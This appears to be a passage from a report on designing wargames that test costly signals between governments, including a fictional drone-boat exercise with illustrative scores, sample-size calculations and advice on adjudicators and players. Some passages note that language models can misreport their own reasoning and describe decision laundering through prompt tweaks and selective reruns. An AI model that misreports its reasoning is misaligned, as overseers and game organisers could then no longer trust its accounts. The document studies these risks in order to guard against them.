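Participants also noticed that the model sometimes seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did. In those turns it was little better than a scripted rival for testing signals, because NATO couldn't learn whether Russia had understood its restraint or firmness. Participants complained that they couldn't tell what Russia intended, and NSI wants future models to explain their choices in more detail. These explanations would help the organisers, but players should not see them until the debrief, since a real Russian government wouldn't supply them. The organisers should also treat them with caution, because League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their own reasoning.

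### Auditing a game before anyone relies on it

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Riedl and Matlin (2026) argue that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case (a documented argument that outsiders can check). Until such a case exists, they would use open-ended games only to stress-test models that influence decisions. They name five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication and a failure of strategic imagination.

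A model that runs a game can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so its adjudication deserves particular attention. In Rivera's game, a model wrote the daily account of the world. If it had described a routine naval exercise as preparation for war, the nations could have responded to an escalation that none of them had chosen.

Some organisers already use models for this work. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars used them to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. These were teaching games, so a bad ruling could mislead students but was unlikely to influence a war plan. An exercise for members of Congress, such as CSIS's game with Red Kraken, is closer to the uses that worry Riedl and Matlin.

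League and Dawson's experiment makes decision laundering easy to imagine. A ministry that wanted to justify a tougher policy could add one instruction to the prompt, rerun the game until it ended in war and present the result as independent evidence. An auditor could not detect this from the final report alone and would need the full prompts, the scoring rules and the results of every run, including any the organisers discarded. Payne has published his code and full results, so somebody could check whether he counted accidents as broken signals when calculating his match rates.

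## How to design an exercise that tests what a signal costs

Organisers have rarely asked both the sender and the receiver how they interpreted the same signal. This table compares ten of the exercises described so far.

| Exercise | Players | Games or teams | Rival | What the organisers varied | Did sender and receiver both judge the same signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | Up to four per team, as planned | 2 games in September | Live | Nothing | Yes, in the plan, but not its cost |
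| Proud Prophet, 1983 | About 200 | 1 game | Live | Nothing | Not in the public record |
| Cyber game by Schneider and colleagues | 580 | 115 teams | None | Cyber weapon and vulnerability | No |
| Drone game by Lin-Greenberg | 28 | 7 teams | Scripted | Drone or crewed aircraft | No |
| Tantalus | 1,090 | 394 games | Live | Nothing; players chose their own threats | No, only whether the receiver changed its plan |
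| AI experiment by CSIS | 29 | 2 exercises | Scripted | Knowledge of the rival's AI | No |
| Misfire game in *Human vs. Machine* | 214 | 48 teams | Scripted | Weapon's accuracy, crew's training, China's reaction | No |
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly 8–12 per game | 43 games | Live | Nothing systematically | No |
| Nuclear crises by Payne | 3 language models | 21 games | Live | Opponent, scenario and deadline | Partly: each model rated its rival's credibility |
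| Svalbard game by NSI | 15 | 1 game | Language model | Nothing | No |

The figure for Proud Prophet comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026).

Counting players can overstate the sample size. Players who debate and decide as a group produce one decision, so Lin-Greenberg treats each game as a single observation. By that count, his 28 players provide seven observations, and the 580 players in the cyber game provide 115.

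The more serious problem is that when exercises with human players randomly varied something, the rival was scripted or absent, so only one side had a view of the signal. Most exercises with people on both sides didn't vary anything. The plan for the Berlin game came closest to what we need, because it had each team write down its intentions and expectations and later read the other's. But it didn't have the teams say what a signal cost. Quek varied the cost in survey experiments and told everyone what it was.

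SIGNAL, a game with board and online versions, has the same limitation as Quek's experiments. Three players lead rival countries, and each round has a costly signalling phase, according to Reddie's slides. The rules fix that cost, so players have little to disagree about. The game is a sensible way to test whether costly signals work, but it can't show whether two governments would agree on how costly an inspection is.

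### An illustration: two ways to prove human control

Nobody has run the following exercise, and its scores are fictional.

In the scenario, a country, the defender, has stationed 20 armed drone boats near a rival's fleet. Its government announces that a person will approve every shot. In half of the games, the president backs this with a public pledge. In the other half, the government instead invites inspectors from a neutral country to examine the boats' software and firing records every month. The company that supplies the software then also pledges never to provide an update that removes the need for approval.

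Four people play the defender's government, two play the company and four play the rival's government, with each team in its own room. Control picks the proof at random. If the defenders could choose, cautious teams might prefer inspections, and nobody could tell whether an effect came from the inspection or the team's caution. Control also secretly tells a few defender teams, the same number in each condition, to plan for automatic fire. The rival's players read in their briefing that this is possible, since otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the offer.

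The exercise has seven steps:

1. The organisers write down the assumption: "The rival will think that the offer costs the defender about as much as the defender thinks it does, and will accept it." They also define acceptance. Here it means that the rival keeps its ships on their usual routes and doesn't allow its captains to fire first.
2. Before anyone sends anything, each team privately estimates what the offer would cost the defender.
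3. The defender's government sends the offer in its own words, and the company sends its pledge.
4. The rival estimates the cost again and decides how to respond. The defender's players guess what the rival's estimate is.
5. Control injects an ambiguous incident. A drone boat fires on a rival patrol boat and injures two sailors. Jamming had interrupted the boat's link to its operator for part of the previous minute.
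6. All teams answer the questions again, and the rival decides what to do about the shooting.
7. In the debrief, control shows everyone both sets of estimates.

Teams need a common unit for cost because they may use phrases like "very costly" differently. In this exercise, the unit is one of the defender's 20 boats, so an offer costs 5 if the defender's government would mind it as much as losing five boats.

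Most of the cost of a public pledge falls on a government that breaks it, so organisers should ask players: "If the defender made this offer and later let the boats fire by themselves, how much would the offer have cost it?" Players should take into account the chance that nobody would find out. Organisers should then ask how many boats a government that would break the pledge would give up to be believed. The rival has good reason to trust the offer only if the first number is higher than the second. Organisers can ask separately what the offer costs a government that keeps its word, which helps show whether an honest government would make it at all.

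Questions can also influence the players. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a 2022 US Naval War College forum on adjudication, recommends surveys after each move to compare what a sender meant with what the receiver perceived. It notes that teams often miss each other's signals, even when the sender thinks they are obvious. But it also warns that a survey can be too crude, or can suggest options that players hadn't considered. For example, a question about inspections will make a rival team think about them. To hide which offer is coming, the first questionnaire could list six possible offers, including some that nobody will make.

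The organisers should first test the incident on people who have seen no offer, and adjust the details until about half of them think the shooting was deliberate. If everyone interprets it the same way, an earlier offer can't make any difference. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes a nine-step process for experimental games. It includes testing a prototype, often a board game, and redesigning the game or even rethinking the whole study if the prototype fails.

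### Reading the scores

These are the fictional results of two games. Costs and gains are in boats.

| Measure | Public pledge | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's estimate of the offer's cost | 12 | 9 |
| Company's estimate | 7 | 13 |
| Rival's estimate after receiving the offer | 3 | 10 |
| Defender's guess at the rival's estimate | 11 | 6 |
| Rival's estimate of what a cheat gains by being believed | 6 | 6 |
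| Rival's belief that a person approves every shot: before the offer | 30% | 30% |
| After the government's offer | 35% | 70% |
| After the company's pledge | 40% | 70% |
| After the incident | 20% | 65% |
| Rival's belief that somebody meant to fire | 40% | 60% |
| Did the rival accept the offer? | No | Yes |

The cost gap is the defender's estimate minus the rival's. For the pledge it is 12 − 3 = 9. The defender thinks breaking its word would be a disaster, while the rival expects voters to forgive the breach. The rival's estimate of 3 is also lower than the 6 that a cheat would gain, so the rival concludes that a cheat would have made the same pledge. For the inspection the gap is 9 − 10 = −1, and the rival's estimate of 10 is well above 6.

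A small gap between the teams' estimates isn't enough, because both teams can agree on a cost that is less than what a cheat would gain. A large negative gap is also dangerous, because it lets a cheat win trust at little cost.

A second gap, between the defender's guess and the rival's actual estimate, may matter more. In the pledge game, the defender thinks the rival puts the cost at 11, but the rival puts it at 3. Because the defender thinks it has been generous, it may take the rival's continued caution as a sign of hostility instead of recognizing that the pledge failed and offering something else. In the inspection game, the defender guesses 6 when the rival's estimate is 10, so it might add concessions it doesn't need.

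The company's scores show that the company and the government may disagree, even though both are on the sending side. The company scores the inspection at 13, perhaps because inspectors would see code that its competitors want. If the company refused to cooperate, the government might be unable to carry out its offer. The company's own pledge raised the rival's belief by five points in one game and not at all in the other. This is weak evidence, because the rival had always heard the government's pledge first. A larger exercise could include the company's pledge in a random half of the games.

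The inspection looks like a clear success until the incident, when the rival's trust in human approval makes an accident harder to explain. A sponsor who recorded only whether the rival accepted the offer would miss this, so the organisers should ask separately about the approval rule and about the shooting.

Averages can hide misunderstandings because positive and negative gaps cancel out. Gaps of 9, −7, 8 and −10 average zero, although all four pairs of teams misjudged each other badly. The organisers should also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring sign, which is 8.5 here.

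In the debrief, players should write down the reasons for their scores before they see the other team's, because people tend to revise their memories once they know the answer. Control can then ask the rival's players what would have raised their estimate. Different inspectors might help if the players say they never believed the inspectors would be neutral, but wouldn't help if they say the software could change the day after a visit.

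### How many teams it takes

Suppose that half of the rival teams accept the offer when it comes with a pledge, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% with an inspection. The power formula used for the CSIS experiment gives:

n per condition = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

That is 36 rival teams in each condition, or 72 games. With ten people per game, the exercise needs 720 players, more than Schneider and colleagues recruited for the cyber game at 11 locations, one of them online. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 65%, would take 167 teams per condition. To find out whether either proof is better than no proof, the organisers would need a third condition in which the defender makes only the announcement. That would bring the total for the larger effect to 108 teams.

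Few sponsors can pay for this. A sponsor that can recruit only six teams should probably have all six play the rival and send them prepared messages. A separate group of people who have worked on such offers in government can supply the defender's estimate.

With three teams per condition, even a perfect result would be unconvincing. If three of the six teams would have accepted any offer, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three would be assigned to the inspection condition. The sponsor will learn more if every team judges both proofs, with three teams seeing the pledge first and three seeing the inspection first. If all six then say that the inspection costs the defender more, the result is unlikely to be luck, because teams with no preference would all choose the same proof only 1 time in 32. However, seeing the first proof may affect a team's opinion of the second.

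Six teams can also be enough to detect a large cost gap. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 4 boats, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±4, so an average gap of 9 boats would be distinguishable from zero but a gap of 3 would not. This interval reflects only disagreement among the rival teams. It doesn't account for the possibility that the people who supplied the defender's estimate were unusual too.

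Small exercises are most useful for discovering problems. A misunderstanding that would occur in 30% of games has an 88% chance of turning up at least once in six games. But even if all six teams understand the offer, the true rate of misunderstanding could still be nearly 40%.

### Who should play

The rival's players matter most, because the exercise is about how they judge someone else's sacrifice. Ideally they have worked for the government they are playing, or at least studied how its officials argue about such sacrifices. They also need something to lose. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends fuller teams for adversaries and neutral parties, since players with an interest in their own team's success will criticise the home side's plans. The rival should do badly if it trusts a cheat, and also if it turns down an honest offer and stays in a dangerous standoff, because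 a team penalised only for trusting a cheat will reject every offer.

The company's players should include someone who has negotiated a government contract. The sponsor shouldn't play the defender, because an official whose ministry has proposed a pledge has an interest in seeing it work. That official might learn a lot from playing the rival.

An online game can recruit many players at lower cost, but filling each game can be difficult. SIGNAL attracted thousands of people, yet Whetzel and colleagues report that visitors complained of waiting several minutes for a game because three players were seldom online at once. Members of the research team took turns on "play duty" to fill the gaps. Most of the sessions used for research came from paid participants, and about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public.

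A sensible compromise is to compare the two proofs online with many ordinary players, then run a few games with officials. If the officials' cost estimates fall well outside the range of the other players' estimates, the large sample is a poor guide to how governments would judge those costs, even if its results are precise.

### Prepared messages or live opponents

The organisers need people on both sides to compare two estimates of the same signal, but the sides don't have to play at the same time. Six defender teams could write their offers on one day, and control could show each offer to several rival teams later. This needs fewer players and still uses offers written by people who had to decide what to say. However, rival teams that read the same offer may react alike, so 12 teams reading one offer provide less information than 12 teams reading different ones.

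What happens after the incident is harder for control to script, because a rival may demand the firing records and the defender may refuse, apologise or offer half of them. An exercise that tests whether two governments can talk their way out of a misunderstanding has to let them reply to each other. The organisers will then need to run more games, as they would with any live rival.

A language model could play the defender and answer the rival's questions at any hour, but it would be a weaker choice for the rival. NSI found that its AI-played Russia had trouble representing leadership psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions, which could all lead a real government to dismiss an offer that looks generous on paper. Organisers of online games should also watch for accidental substitutions. When someone lost their connection to SIGNAL, the remaining players could continue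 with a computer-controlled replacement. Organisers studying how people judge signals should keep the results of such games separate.

### Menus and free choice

A fixed list of options makes answers easy to count, which is why CSIS restricted its players' options. But Lin-Greenberg avoided multiple-choice answers because they limit outcomes unrealistically, and his drone teams combined measures in ways that a designer might not have listed.

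The team playing the rival in the drone-boat exercise could write its response in its own words and then tick the matching items on a list, as teams did in the cyber game by Schneider and colleagues. If the team writes that it will "keep a careful eye on the boats" but ticks an option that lets captains fire first, the organisers can ask what it meant. Two people who don't know which proof the team received should decide whether the written response counts as acceptance, and the organisers should report how often those two people disagree.

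The list of options on the form must include waiting. League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action. People who have set aside a day to play out a crisis want to do something, whereas a real government may spend that day waiting for a report. If the form doesn't offer "no change for now", the team playing the rival may order a patrol just to have an answer, even if it has accepted the offer.

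### Adjudicators

Adjudicators can change the result of an exercise without meaning to. In *Article Review 157*, Tecott (2022) argues that an article on wargaming by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues pays too little attention to adjudicators. They often work in a hurry and out of sight, and they have their own teaching or research goals. Some push the game in the direction they want without acknowledging it. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Pentagon leaders admit to unsound adjudication in their wargames.

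Adjudicators can have very little time. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the Naval War College, told the 2022 forum that a game with two moves a day leaves about two hours to adjudicate each move. In a large game called Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. A single panel taking that many orders in turn would have about ten seconds for each if it had two hours. Pellegrino also doubted that experience helps as much as people think. Modern officers have mostly practised in peacetime, and nobody has much experience of fighting off 20 bombers at sea. Experience with armed drone boats is similarly limited.

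At the forum, Reid Pauly, who studied the Cold War games, described one of the few in which players used nuclear weapons. According to Burns and colleagues, the Soviet team had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and control carried it out without giving the team a chance to confirm it. An audience member objected that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The decision to use nuclear weapons in this game was therefore partly control's, and the result shouldn't be attributed to the players alone.

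In the drone-boat exercise, the riskiest rulings would be about what the rival notices. An adjudicator who thinks inspections are worthless could rule that the inspectors find the records incomplete, and the rival's trust would collapse. There are several ways to reduce this problem:

- The organisers can write every ruling before the first game and use the same ones throughout. In the version above, the shooting is the only event that control has to impose.
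- If improvised rulings are unavoidable, an adjudicator who doesn't know which proof the defender offered should make them wherever possible.
- Two panels can judge the same moves separately. If they often disagree, the organisers know that the outcome depends on who was in the room.

Lin-Greenberg avoided adjudication by giving his teams no opponent, and SIGNAL avoided it with fixed rules. Fixed rules still apply the designers' opinions in advance, but outsiders can read the rules and object to them.

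Open debate, another common remedy, would undermine this exercise. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that runs wargames for the US military, recommends letting everyone hear experts argue about what a move achieves. That makes adjudication easier to follow, but here it would reveal what the defender meant by its offer, when the exercise is supposed to test whether the rival's players can work that out themselves.

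AI adjudicators would be quick, and they could be consistent if they followed the rules. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes a trial in Norway in November 2025 in which AI ran a whole wargame. The AI produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It did much better in a later test with human participants and rules in a structured format. The first result is worrying because players may not question a wrong ruling that sounds right.

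### Whether players would do the same in a crisis

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues defend wargames for their ecological validity, meaning how closely behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in real life. In Tecott's summary of their case, games absorb players more than surveys do, experienced players resemble real decision-makers, and players discuss their choices with others and face the consequences. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to use games to explain outcomes, not to predict them.

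Tecott finds this inconsistent, because a game that identifies what causes people to trust an offer should also improve our guesses about when they will trust one. She is right, and a sponsor who learned nothing about real governments would have wasted the money. But she also thinks it is a leap to assume that players behave like leaders who might lose cities and millions of lives.

The difference in stakes could make players more or less cautious. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timelines may make them more willing to take risks. But a participant at the Naval War College forum suggested that players in the Cold War games had held back because they didn't want their colleagues to see them as warmongers. We can't assume these effects cancel out. Sepinsky added that even the people who would make the real decision might decide differently in the game.

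The choice of method can also change the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) examines whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. The weapons had this effect in survey experiments, but the effect was weaker in the game SIGNAL. The game is more interactive than a survey, which is a reason to prefer it, but nobody can check either result against a real nuclear crisis fought with such weapons.

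This suggests trusting some results of the drone-boat exercise more than others. If 80% of rival teams accept an inspection, that is no reason to expect a real government to do so 80% of the time. The finding that inspections do better than pledges is more likely to hold, because anything that makes players unusually bold or timid affects both conditions. It could still fail if fear changes how people judge one of the two. For example, a government that expects an attack tomorrow may see no value in an inspection next month.

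The cost estimates may be the most realistic part of the exercise. Officials usually estimate the cost of an inspection at a desk, with time to consult colleagues, and a game can imitate that better than it can the minutes after a shooting. Researchers could check this by basing an exercise on a disguised historical crisis for which both governments' archives are open, then comparing the players' estimates with those each government recorded at the time. They would have to exclude anyone who recognised the crisis.
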